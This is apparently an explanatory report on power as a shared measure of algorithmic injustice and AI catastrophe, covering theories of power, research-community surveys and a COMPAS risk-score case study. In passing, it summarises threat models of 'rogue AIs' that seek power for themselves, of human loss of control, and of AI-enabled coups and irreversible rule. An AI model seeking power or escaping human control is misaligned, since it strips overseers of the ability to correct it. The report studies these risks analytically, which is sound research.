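# Who Gains Control Through AI: Power as a Common Measure of Algorithmic Injustice and AI Catastrophe

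## The proposal to study who gains control through AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that ranks job applicants, recognises faces, writes text and does other work that once needed human judgement. Most researchers who study the harm it can do belong to one of two communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study systems already in use, such as hiring software that scores women lower, cameras that track people through a city, and automated decisions that nobody is accountable for. AI safety researchers focus mainly on catastrophe. They worry that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems, that such systems could take over, or that somebody could use them to kill on a huge scale.

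Ethics researchers want "fairness", which means, roughly, that an algorithm does not treat people worse because of their race, sex or other group. Safety researchers want "alignment", which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, say the two communities differ in how they diagnose harm. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to suspect a badly specified objective function, the quantity an algorithm is designed to maximize or minimize. Ethics researchers tend to see old inequalities that the system has absorbed and spread, and they ask whose interests the objective represents.

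Some AI ethics and AI safety researchers have proposed asking who gains control through an AI system, and over whom. Control here means the ability to steer a particular system or decision and to correct it when it goes wrong. Power is the broader term for an actor's capacity to bring about outcomes, including by shaping what others do, want or are able to choose. These researchers propose that AI causes power shifts both in the everyday injustices that ethics researchers document and in the disasters that safety researchers try to prevent. A power shift is a change in who holds power over whom, compared with what would have happened without the system.

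### From fairness to power

The best-known version of the proposal came from AI ethics. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, a machine-learning researcher, gave a talk in 2019 on how machine learning shifts power, and published the argument in *Nature* the following July as *Don’t ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair* (2020). Kalluri objects that "fair" and "good" are loose enough to fit almost any system. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) points out that researchers have defined fairness in many ways that cannot all hold at once. A company can therefore choose the definition that its product happens to meet. Even a demanding definition can leave out the power a system gives its users. If engineers make a face-recognition system equally accurate for every ethnic group, it is fair in one respectable sense, but the police force that buys it can still use it to follow everyone.

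Kalluri also objects to the field's view of itself as neutral. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) reproduces a passage in which Kalluri argues that researchers who believe they are neutral overlook biased data and end up building systems that "sanctify the status quo". Kalluri's remedy is to expose systems that concentrate power and to build new ones with the people they will affect.

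The proposal combines a descriptive question, whose power grew and whose shrank, with a standard for judging the answer. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, paraphrasing Kalluri, gives the standard when it says that real ethical work moves power from the most powerful to the least. The safety literature contains a reason to accept the question but reject the standard.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives that reason. It is an early statement from the safety side that AI could make the concentration of power extreme and perhaps irreversible. If AI helps many more people design a deadly pathogen, power in the hands of the weak endangers everyone. Governments afraid of terrorism might respond with intense surveillance and keep advanced AI within a trusted minority. That response could go too far, because the minority would have tools for persuasion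 and monitoring as well as autonomous weapons, and could use them to lock in its rule.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that control gained through AI could be irreversible because AI could remove two weaknesses of past dictatorships. Those dictatorships needed millions of citizens to serve as willing officials, and they often collapsed at a vulnerable moment such as the ruler's death. AI could do much of the officials' work, and it does not die. The argument extends to companies, which could use AI to drown out citizens' voices in politics, and to moral beliefs, because a regime that made today's values permanent would also preserve today's moral mistakes.

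Concentration of power is a small part of the 2023 overview by Hendrycks and colleagues. It fills one subsection under "malicious use", one of four categories of risk. The others are competitive races, accidents inside organisations, and "rogue AIs", which includes AI systems that seek power for themselves. Safety researchers only later made AI-enabled coups a separate subject of study. In such a coup, a few people seize a state with AI in place of human supporters. The two texts show where the question came from, but neither measures a power shift. Kalluri wrote a short opinion article, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a survey for a general audience, with invented stories to illustrate the dangers.

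They also disagree about policy, which is easy to miss because they both use the word "power." Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to the most dangerous models, though they concede that keeping powerful AI in few hands could worsen inequality of power. Kalluri sees that inequality as the problem to attack.

### How separate the communities are

The two sides mostly do not work together, even if they have arrived at nearly the same question. The published numbers make the size of the gap between them look more certain than it is.

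Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard those whose main topic was neither field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labeled a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and "mixed" if they came from both. Only 609 papers were mixed. They classified authors the same way, using the combined keywords from everything each author had written. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers, linking any two who had written together.

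In this network, 83.1% of co-authorship ties stay within one camp. The figure is 73.5% for safety authors taken separately and 68.2% for ethics authors. The three percentages fit together exactly if every counted tie joins two people who each belong to one of the two camps. But 51% of authors in the network are mixed, so the count either leaves out their ties or sorts them into a camp. If it leaves them out, the 83.1% figure describes the half of the network where separation is strongest. The separation is still marked, since random pairing among the unmixed authors would put only about half of the ties within a camp.

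The finding about bridges is weaker. In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the links between the camps to 5% of papers. In their results table, however, the 5% are authors, not papers, and these best-connected authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps. When the researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels over the same network, the share was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration would therefore exist without any divide, because most co-authorship networks are connected largely through a few prolific people.

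Distances between authors are ambiguous too. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. That gap is real, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected this closely.

The keyword method is also imprecise. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety list wrongly caught 41.3% and the ethics list 56%, so the language model was needed to remove irrelevant papers. Its decisions agreed closely with those of human annotators, but the sorting into camps still depends on the keywords. This matters here because "power-seeking" is a safety keyword, while "power dynamics" and "power asymmetry" are ethics keywords, so the camp a paper on power is assigned to depends partly on its choice of phrase. The sample also leaves out journals and preprints, and safety researchers publish much of their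 work as preprints and blog posts.

A second survey, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), found a similar gap in different material. It covered 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety publications, including preprints. A language model scored each paper on how far it engaged with the other field and how far it integrated the two. It classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengaged", while 59 papers connected the fields and 32 attacked the other field. The 95.4% figure is hard to interpret because a narrow technical paper on robustness counts as disengaged merely for sticking to its subject. The scoring was also difficult, and the researchers' own ratings agreed only moderately with the model's until they reviewed the disagreements. A simpler count from the same study is more persuasive, since it found that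 three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

### Distraction and scoping

Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two arguments, one from each side. They do not try to settle either.

Ethics researchers who make the distraction argument say that talent, money and attention are finite, so whatever goes to speculative catastrophes is lost to people whom AI is harming now, many of them already marginalised. They argue that justice for these people is put off until somebody has solved the problem of superintelligence. The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most advanced systems. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers working on AI's harm to society. In one such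 reply, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) dismissed "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'" and pointed instead to companies that were "rapidly centralizing power". So one side was making its case in terms of power even at the height of the dispute.

That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement on extinction risk. Its organisers answered the charge in TIME, where they called the choice between present harm and future risk false because both "share a common core". They also listed entrenched imbalances of power among AI's ongoing problems.

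Experiments can test part of the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online studies with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some people read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, but did not consistently lower concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. People still rated AI as much more capable of causing these immediate harms than extinction, and much more likely to do so. There was some evidence of distraction in one study, where readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms lower, but the difference was only marginally significant and did not appear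 in the next, larger study.

The experiments are decent evidence about the public's worries after seeing headlines once. But the distraction argument is mostly about grants, jobs and regulators' time, which the experiments did not measure. A common measure of power would not answer that argument either, because two projects that study the same thing can still compete for the same grant.

By contrast, the scoping argument is that critiques of whole social systems give engineers advice that nobody can put into a model. A programmer cannot work out from "justice" and "inclusivity" what to change in the training process. Kalluri's question faces the same objection, since "shift power to those who have least" is not an objective function either.

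The objection depends on the assumption that the remedy must be built into the model. But ethics researchers often recommend regulation, outside oversight, or giving affected people a say in the design, and a law can work without being translated into code. Safety researchers also rely on measures that are no easier to program than "justice". To counter concentrated power, Hendrycks and colleagues propose legal liability for developers and a balance between access to AI and government surveillance, and they hope that a democratically accountable body will control the most dangerous systems. The scoping argument therefore justifies only a demand for precision. Anyone who says that a system shifted power should be able to say from whom and to whom, and give evidence.

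### Two readings of the claim

The claim that power is the variable common to algorithmic injustice and AI catastrophe can mean two quite different things.

On the same-quantity reading, the same thing changes in every case, but the cases differ in how much it changes and for how many people. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the strongest form of this position, that all the key harms from AI are instances of power concentrating in and through AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh more cautiously list as an open problem how to place present algorithmic bias and future loss of control on "a common continuum of power asymmetry and loss of human agency".

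The strong form has trouble covering the risks in Hendrycks and colleagues' overview. Bioterrorism becomes more likely as dangerous skills spread, which is the opposite of concentration. A laboratory accident that releases a dangerous system may give no person or group more power. "Power shift" covers more of these cases than "power concentration" does, but the more the term covers, the more it risks the looseness that Kalluri found in "fair".

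On the causal reading, present power shifts help to bring about later catastrophe, but the two need not be the same sort of thing. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) set out this view in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, a year before the Hendrycks overview. They borrow the idea of a risk factor, a condition that is not itself an existential catastrophe but makes one more likely or leaves people less able to respond. War between great powers is the standard example. They look for such factors in the effects of AI on states, companies and citizens. Rivalry between the United States and China over AI could weaken safety precautions and international cooperation, and so raise the chance of armed conflict. Technology companies may grow too strong for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted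 Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. Automated surveillance gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present these causal chains as hypotheses and do not estimate the probability of any link.

Either reading could be true without the other. A pay algorithm might move power from drivers to a company in the same sense that a coup moves it from voters to a junta, yet make a coup no more likely. Conversely, a surveillance network built for ordinary policing might one day help a usurper keep control of a country, even if no scale could compare the wrong done to one misidentified suspect with the loss of a democracy. To support the same-quantity reading, researchers would need a definition of power that stays fixed from case to case and a way to compare amounts of it. To support the causal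 reading, they would have to show that an earlier shift in power made a later one more likely, which is hard to do for catastrophes that have not happened.

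## What power means, and six questions for every case

Several definitions of power stay fixed from case to case. Political theorists have argued about the word since at least the 1950s, and they disagree even about whether A can have power over B when B has noticed nothing and has no complaint.

### Five theories

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl treated power as a relation between people. A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A police officer who sends traffic off its usual route has power over the drivers, but a man who stands on a street corner and orders them to keep to the right does not, because they would have done so anyway.

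Dahl also put a number on it. Take the probability that B does something when A acts, and subtract the probability that B does it when A does not act:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

M is the amount of A's power over B, for that response and that means of getting it. In Dahl's example, a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If his professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so the professor's power over his holiday reading is 0.98. An AI system can supply the means. Suppose a delivery company's app picks out an unpopular order and offers a bonus for it, raising the chance that a courier accepts from 0.2 to 0.7. The company's power over that choice is then 0.5.

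The formula does not include A's intentions, but the researcher has to pick the right A. Dahl describes a company president whose employees always follow his new policies, although the head of sales proposed every one of them. A clerk who approves whatever a program recommends is in the same position as the president. To find who holds the power, a researcher would have to look at the people who wrote or bought the program.

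In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) objected that many researchers on local politics looked for power only in decisions. A community's rules and values can also keep a grievance from becoming an issue. They cite a study of a small American town whose school administrators kept quiet about their complaints because the town settled everything by unanimous vote and its leaders held rural values that the administrators did not expect to overcome. A housing office could get the same result with a complaints chatbot whose menu has no entry for "the scoring rule is unfair". Bachrach and Baratz admit that nobody can observe a decision that never happened, but they think a researcher can find the unspoken grievance and whatever held it back. For the chatbot, that would mean comparing what tenants tell an interviewer with what reaches the complaints log.

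Steven Lukes went further in his 1974 book *Power: A Radical View*, arguing that A may also exercise power by shaping what B wants, so that B has no grievance to suppress. The owners of a video feed would have this sort of power if the feed gradually gave viewers a taste for the outrage that keeps them watching. On this view, B's contentment no longer counts as evidence against power, so a researcher has to say what B would have wanted otherwise, and can easily read their own preferences into the answer. In *Power and luck* (2012), Lukes and a co-author still prefer the wider view, and suggest that a focus on strategic choices rules out questions about power. Bachrach and Baratz would not call shaping B's wants power, because they classify manipulation, where B does not know that anyone is making a demand, as a kind of force.

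In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), the French philosopher Michel Foucault treated observation as a source of power. His model was a prison designed so that a guard in a central tower can see every cell, but the prisoners cannot tell whether he is looking, so they begin to police themselves. Schools, barracks and hospitals exercise a similar power when they examine people and compare them with a norm, and on this view no single ruler owns that power. Office software that scores the tone of employees' emails would be a present-day case, since people who know about the score will adjust their writing to it even if no manager ever reads the emails.

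In Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997), A dominates B when A can interfere with B at will and nothing checks A, even if A never does anything. The standard example is a slave who is unfree even though his kindly master never gives an order. An online marketplace that can close a seller's account without giving reasons or allowing an appeal dominates the seller in this sense, even if it never closes one. If the seller never thinks about the danger and trades exactly as before, M is zero, but Pettit would still object to the marketplace's power.

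### Power over people and power to achieve ends

All five theories are mainly about power over people, which is different from power to achieve ends. A carpenter who buys a better saw gains the second kind without anybody else losing any. Who Rules America's *Studying power* quotes Max Weber's definition of power as the chance to realise one's own will even against resistance, which includes a little of both.

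The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, separates "power to" from "power over" and concentrates on "power over". He thinks theories of distributive justice can already deal with "power to", because the main questions there are who gets the new abilities and whether they can do harm with them. For instance, language models might give people some of the professional expertise they cannot afford, though he expects AI mostly to empower those who are already well off.

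A person can gain power to act while someone else gains power over her. A tenant who uses a chatbot to write legal letters has more power to defend herself. If her landlord uses the same chatbot to serve notices on a thousand tenants at once, he may have more power over her. The broad definition of power as a capacity to bring about outcomes covers both changes, so anyone who reports a power shift has to say which kind it is.

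### Lazar's automatic authorities

Lazar calls automated systems "Automatic Authorities" when people use them to exercise power over others by largely determining what others may know, what they may have and what options they face. These systems can affect people's interests directly, for example by allocating housing or informing parole decisions. They can also change people's options, or change their beliefs and desires, as search engines and recommendation systems do.

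Some of these power relations are new. In its virtual world Horizon, Meta put a four-foot boundary around every user's avatar so that nobody could grope another user. Meta made this rule impossible to break, while a legislature can only punish people who break its rules. Chatbot developers do something similar when they make the model refuse certain requests. Lazar accepts that they do this partly for safety, but points out that the refusals also govern users, who have no recourse when a vague term of service is used against them.

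AI also strengthens older power relations. A lender has always had some power over a borrower who misses a car payment, but debt collection is slow and unreliable. If software disables the car until payments resume, the penalty becomes nearly certain, which affects the borrower much as a harsher penalty would. Lazar describes this as an increase in the degree of power. The scope of power also increases when people rely on computers in more parts of their lives, because whoever runs the systems can then affect more of their choices.

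Concentration, on his account, concerns how many people one actor has power over. When Mark Zuckerberg or Elon Musk has a feed algorithm adjusted, the change can reach millions or billions of people. The effect on each person may be tiny, but in an evenly divided electorate, an owner who could shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent might decide the result. The head of a firm that sells risk scores to courts can similarly influence bail decisions in many places at once, which used to require legislation or a court ruling.

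Lazar argues that one person's power over another is open to objection whatever its purpose, even if the outcomes are good. It puts the other person's freedom at risk. It also makes the two unequal, however kindly the stronger one behaves, and if it settles the terms on which everyone lives, it takes that choice away from the public. Good results may outweigh these objections but cannot fully answer them, so he applies three standards. Substantive justification concerns what the power is for. Procedural legitimacy concerns how people exercise it, which includes treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and letting those affected contest decisions and remove officials who persistently misbehave. Proper authority concerns who exercises the power and whether they have a right to.

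Lazar illustrates the last standard with smartphone contact tracing for Covid-19. Health authorities could have learned more from a central database of people's contacts, but people would have had less privacy. Google and Apple chose a decentralised system that could not feed into manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar denies that two companies had the authority to decide for everybody.

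This demand is stricter than Kalluri's, which asks developers to build systems with the people those systems affect. Lazar thinks such participation is important but not enough as long as the company keeps the final decision. He similarly argues that even a perfectly aligned AI system would meet only the standard about ends. He also doubts that an AI system could ever have proper authority to govern, so he would rather prevent the deployment of AI systems that govern than perfect them.

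I find one of his claims hard to fit with the rest.

He says that chatbots such as ChatGPT pretty clearly themselves exercise power over their users, but on his own test a system exercises power itself only if nobody else effectively controls it. Where a company decides what its chatbot refuses, the company holds the power over those refusals. His essay gives examples but no measurements, so it explains how automation can increase the degree or scope of power but not how much any particular system has done so.

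### How several parties can lose control at once

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who warn of "loss of control" to AI often don't define control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excluding goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising.

To be in control, an actor must be able to set goals and change them. It also needs a feedback loop, in which it senses the state of the world, decides what to do, intervenes, and senses again. The loop must be strong and fast enough to handle the disturbances it meets, so a heating system that works in an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Whoever carries out parts of a plan must also have goals that fit the whole plan. Chin and colleagues trace each way of losing control to a failure to meet one of these requirements.

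One party can lose control, in this sense, without another gaining it. If people swamp a court with fake evidence made by AI, the court can lose control of its proceedings even though no AI system gains it. Chin and colleagues also mention cases in the Netherlands in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud. They treat these as a conflict between the system and the goals of the body that deployed it. The applicants presumably lost some control over their own finances too, so a single failure can reduce the control of both sides.

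The definition is very broad. A truck driver whose brakes fail has lost control, but nobody has gained power over him. Evidence that people lost control therefore does not by itself show that power has shifted.

### One benefits decision under each theory

Suppose a woman receives a housing benefit. The agency's software reads her payroll record, correctly finds that she now earns more than the legal limit, and stops the payment. An official with the same file would also have stopped it, but she could have appealed an official's decision and cannot appeal the software's.

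For Dahl, the answer depends on which of her actions one examines. If losing the money makes her take extra shifts, the agency has power over her working hours, but it would also have had that power with an official in charge. However, her chance of appealing has fallen to zero, so the agency now has more power over whether she appeals.

If she accepts the decision as reasonable, Bachrach and Baratz would call it authority, not power. If she objects and the agency stops the money anyway, they would call it force, because the agency does not need her compliance. They would probably care more about the missing appeal. A hearing is one of the few places where a claimant can argue that the income limit itself is too low, and without hearings that complaint may never become a public issue.

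If the claimant accepted the decision because she thought the computer was always right, Lukes would still want to know how she came to believe that. Foucault would look at the payroll record, because a claimant who knows that the agency sees every payslip may turn down overtime to stay under the limit, and a right of appeal would not change that. Pettit would care little that this decision was correct. If the agency could have made a mistake or suddenly changed its rules, and she could have done nothing about it, she depends on its goodwill.

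The decision may well meet Lazar's standard about ends, but it fails his standard about procedure. Whether it meets his standard about authority depends on who set the rule, because an elected legislature has a claim to authority that a software contractor lacks.

By Chin and colleagues' definition, she has not lost control of the benefit, because someone no longer entitled to it cannot plausibly aim to keep it. But appeals are one way an agency learns of its errors. Without them, she cannot get the next wrong decision corrected, and the agency may not notice it. The agency has gained power over her and, at the same time, lost some control of its own system.

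The theorists differ about what to look for, so more facts about the woman would not settle these disagreements. Recording several features of a case separately is safer than picking one theory and reporting a single verdict.

### The six questions

The following six questions are this report's own device for doing that, and each case ends with brief answers to them.

1. Who gains control? The answer may be a company, a state, a small group, an AI system or, as in the flooded court, nobody.
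2. Over whom? Workers, voters and suspects can all be subject to the same system in different ways, and a group may gain power to do things while somebody else gains power over it.
3. By what means? A system may threaten or reward people, remove an option, keep a complaint off the agenda, shape what people want, or watch them until they watch themselves.
4. How much, compared with no AI? This is the subtraction in Dahl's formula, applied to the system as a whole. The right comparison is usually with whatever people would have used instead, such as an official with a file and prejudices of their own.
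5. Can those affected refuse or contest it? Pettit and Lazar both make this central, and a correct decision can still fail here.
6. Can it be reversed? An appeal can undo one decision, but somebody must also be able to change or withdraw the system. Hendrycks and colleagues' fear of permanent rule is the extreme case.

None of the six questions covers whether the system serves a good end, or how much weight it gives to each person's welfare. A hospital might save lives by shifting power towards its specialists. The answers describe a power shift, but a reader still needs a moral standard, such as Kalluri's or Lazar's, to judge it.

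The answers to the six questions also do not add up to a score. In 1957, Dahl described the difficulty by comparing two cases. He could get each of ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, while the New Haven police could get about half the drivers who parked near his office to leave within the time limit. He concluded that any answer to who had more power would be arbitrary, because no valid scale combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Later researchers have proposed formal measures of power, but measuring one kind of response does not solve this problem. If Dahl is right, the same-quantity reading is hard to defend, because a pay algorithm and a coup differ in all three respects.

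## A criminal risk score and whose interests it counts

Courts in the United States use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. One such program, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with what defendants went on to do. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Narayanan (2025) recounts in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that academics then argued at length about whether unequal error rates matter, because COMPAS did well on other measures of fairness.

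One of those measures is predictive parity, which a risk score satisfies if people labeled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in every group. COMPAS comes close to satisfying it. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, report that 64% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants with a score above 4 reoffended within two years.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A court flags 50 people in the first group, 30 of whom reoffend, and 20 people in the second, 12 of whom reoffend. In both groups, 60% of flagged people reoffend, so the score has predictive parity. But the court has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40%), and only 8 of the 80 in the second (10%). A different score could equalise both the share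 of flagged people who reoffend and the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, but it would miss a larger share of the reoffenders in the first group. No score can equalise all three rates unless the groups reoffend equally often or the score never flags someone who would not reoffend.

### A test that a perfect predictor passes

Maximilian Kasy, an economist, and Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist, focus on what the definitions share more than on which one is right. They argue that the leading ones all take the algorithm owner's aim as given.

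In their model, a decision-maker says yes or no to each person. W is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and c is the cost of a yes. M is whatever the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity or a defendant's reoffending. They call M "merit", which is an odd word for reoffending, but it makes the point that merit here just means relevance to somebody else's goal. The decision-maker tries to maximise

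μ = E[W · (M − c)]

where E is the average over everyone. Predictive parity requires the average merit of the people who get a yes to be the same in every group a:

E[M | W = 1, A = a] = E[M | W = 1]

Suppose an employer knows exactly how productive each applicant would be and can hire anyone she likes. If applicants are either productive (M = 1) or not (M = 0), and the wage is between those values, she maximizes profit by hiring all the productive applicants and nobody else. Every hire in every group then has M = 1, so she passes the test, even if she hires 90% of one group and 5% of another. She would fail only if she pursued something other than profit, measured merit badly or predicted it imperfectly.

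Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, extends the result to employers who only come close to the maximum profit. He proves that the less profit an employer gives up, the smaller the possible difference in hiring rates between equally productive people from two groups. However, the guarantee is weak for small minorities, so a firm could be very close to maximum profit and still treat one badly. Suppose a productive worker brings in $100, the wage is $50, and hiring mistakes cost the employer $0.50 per applicant. If productive members of each group make up a quarter of all applicants, Kasy's formula limits the difference in their hiring rates to 8 percentage points. If one group's share falls to 2%, the limit rises to 54 points.

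### Three objections to fairness measures

Kasy and Abebe first object that these measures legitimise any inequality that merit can justify, without accounting for where the differences in merit came from. Kasy later gave the example of a company that promotes whoever will add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will look after elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, since it maximises profits as intended.

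The second objection is that the measures cover only how the algorithm treats people and leave out inequality outside it. In one invented case, half of the applicants start with an income of 1 and the other half with nothing, and a job adds 1. A subsidy leads the employer to hire everyone from the poorer half, along with the productive members of the richer half. When the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer hires only productive people and passes the test. But the unproductive members of the poorer half now have no income, and the variance of incomes rises from about 0.19 to 0.5.

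The third objection is that the measures compare groups and miss inequality within them. Suppose an employer hires everyone whose work is worth more than it costs, and the average productivity of her hires is 2 in one group and 1.5 in another. A new law requires predictive parity. She complies by turning away the less productive half of the second group, which raises its average to 2. A quarter of all applicants lose jobs she would otherwise have given them, and they are now worse off than the rest of their group.

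A perfect predictor passes the test by definition only if merit is all or nothing. In the last case, the employer knew everyone's productivity and maximised her profit without any constraint, yet she failed the test until the law intervened. The all-or-nothing assumption fits reoffending better than it fits most jobs, because a person either reoffends or doesn't.

The examples prove that a change can improve fairness and worsen inequality at the same time. We can't infer from them how often that happens, because their numbers were chosen for illustration.

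### Working backwards from decisions to weights

Kasy and Abebe would ask how the algorithm affects inequality, both between and within groups, and who gets to pick its objective function, instead of asking whether it is fair. Kalluri asked something close to the second question in the same year, but Kasy and Abebe also try to quantify it.

Normally, an economist who designs a policy first decides how much an extra dollar matters for each person, for instance more for the poor than for the rich. These numbers are called welfare weights, and the best policy follows from them. Kasy and Abebe go in the opposite direction. They take the decisions as given and work out which weights would have made those decisions the best ones. A rule that is optimal for some set of weights treats a person only if

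weight × benefit > cost

The implied weight of anyone who gets the treatment must therefore be higher than cost divided by benefit, and the weight of anyone who doesn't must be lower. Kasy and Abebe suggest these weights are "one measure of the effective social power" of different people.

Suppose a training course costs $100 per person. Someone who would gain $125 from it gets a place, and someone who would gain $200 does not. For both decisions to make sense, the weight on the first person's gain must be above 100/125, or 0.8, and the weight on the second's must be below 100/200, or 0.5. Whoever wrote the rule acted as if a dollar for the first person mattered more than a dollar for the second.

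The method gives only a range for each weight, and the ranges often don't show whether anyone was favoured. If the person who would gain 200 got the place instead, her weight would be above 0.5 and the other person's below 0.8, so both could be 0.6. When the cost is the same for everyone, the weights show favouritism only if someone gets the treatment ahead of a person who would have gained at least as much.

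The formula is harder to apply in criminal courts. Jail usually harms the person who goes there, so treating jail as the benefit produces a negative weight. It makes more sense to treat release as the benefit and set it against the danger to the public. But this danger varies by defendant, and the formula uses one value for everyone. A judge who cared equally about two defendants might still release the safer one and hold the other. To infer the weights, someone would first have to assign a value to the harm from the crimes each defendant might commit.

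### What the COMPAS exercise measured

Kasy and Abebe try out their approach on ProPublica's data by comparing three sets of scores. In the first, which they call affirmative action, they take one point off every Black defendant's score and add one to every white defendant's. The second is the actual COMPAS scores. In the third, perfect prediction, everyone who reoffended within two years gets a 10 and everyone else a 1.

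They then estimate how long each defendant would have spent in jail under each set of scores. They use a causal forest, a machine-learning method that estimates how an effect varies with people's characteristics. Here the characteristics are race, sex, age, previous offences, three counts of juvenile offences and the degree of the charge.

| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
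|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, among Black / white defendants scoring above 4 | 67% / 55% | 64% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
| Average days in jail, Black / white | 49.1 / 36.9 | 53.0 / 29.5 | 65.9 / 42.9 |
| Black–white gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range in days, all defendants | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

At each step, predictive parity improves and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of defendants' jail times) grows. This supports the claim that fairness and equality can conflict. Kasy and Abebe also write that inequality between the racial groups increases from one scenario to the next, but in their figures the gap nearly doubles when they remove the adjustment for race, then shrinks by half a day under perfect prediction. It shrinks more in relative terms, with Black defendants' average going from 80% above white defendants' to 54% above.

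The estimates also depend on the assumption that scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics. Otherwise the forest will attribute to the score the effects of other differences between high and low scorers. Two men of the same age with the same record and the same degree of charge may have done very different things, and a judge would know that. The paper calls the assumption "strong", and in slides for a talk, *Fairness, equality, and power in algorithmic decision making*, Abebe and Kasy (2021) describe it as "Not credible, but useful for illustration."

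The perfect-prediction column deserves the least trust. In that scenario, average jail time for all defendants rises by 13 days, although about the same share of them score above 4. According to the paper's histogram, a high score adds between 70 and 90 days for nearly everyone. Because the effects are so similar, giving the high scores to different people should change the average by only a few days. Kasy and Abebe do not explain the discrepancy, and the large increase in the interquartile range comes from the same column.

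Kasy and Abebe's COMPAS analysis is entirely about inequality. They don't calculate any implied weights, so their measure of power remains a proposal.

### Are the weights a measure of power?

Even with better data, a low weight could come from a mistake. Kasy's 2024 review cites an algorithm that healthcare providers use to find the patients who most need extra care. It gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients because it predicted the cost of their care, which also depends on income and insurance. The implied weights would make it look as if somebody cared less about Black patients, but the cause was a bad proxy. A group with more influence might well have got the error fixed sooner, but the evidence for that would have to come from the history of complaints about the algorithm, since the weights would be the same either way.

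Ignorance has the same effect. Suppose the people who allocate the training course give everyone a weight of 1 but wrongly believe the second applicant would gain only 90. They will turn her down, and an economist who knows she would have gained 200 will conclude that they gave her a weight below 0.5.

If a statute requires judges to detain everyone on a certain charge, those defendants will have low implied weights in every courtroom, whatever the judges think of them. In that case, the legislature holds the power. Kasy notes that American discrimination law permits a practice that hits one group harder if it is a "business necessity". Lawmakers therefore also give employers part of their freedom to pursue profit.

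A more basic problem is that being useful to a powerful person is different from having power. An engineer whom every company wants to hire will have a high implied weight even if she had no say in their hiring rules. In their slides, Abebe and Kasy complain that fairness and inequality are both about the people being treated, and that nobody asks "Who is on the other side of the algorithm?" But the implied weights are also about the people being treated. At best they show whose interests a rule serves, not who wrote it or whether anyone could have stopped them.

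### Narayanan's category error

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error. In his view, fairness is a property of the whole system that makes a decision, including the judges, the rules and the society around them, and has little to do with the statistical properties of one piece of software.

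He asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. The state would still be locking people up for crimes they had not committed. Defendants would still struggle to understand or challenge their scores, and neighbourhoods would still suffer from having many people in jail. None of these objections requires a comparison between Black and white defendants.

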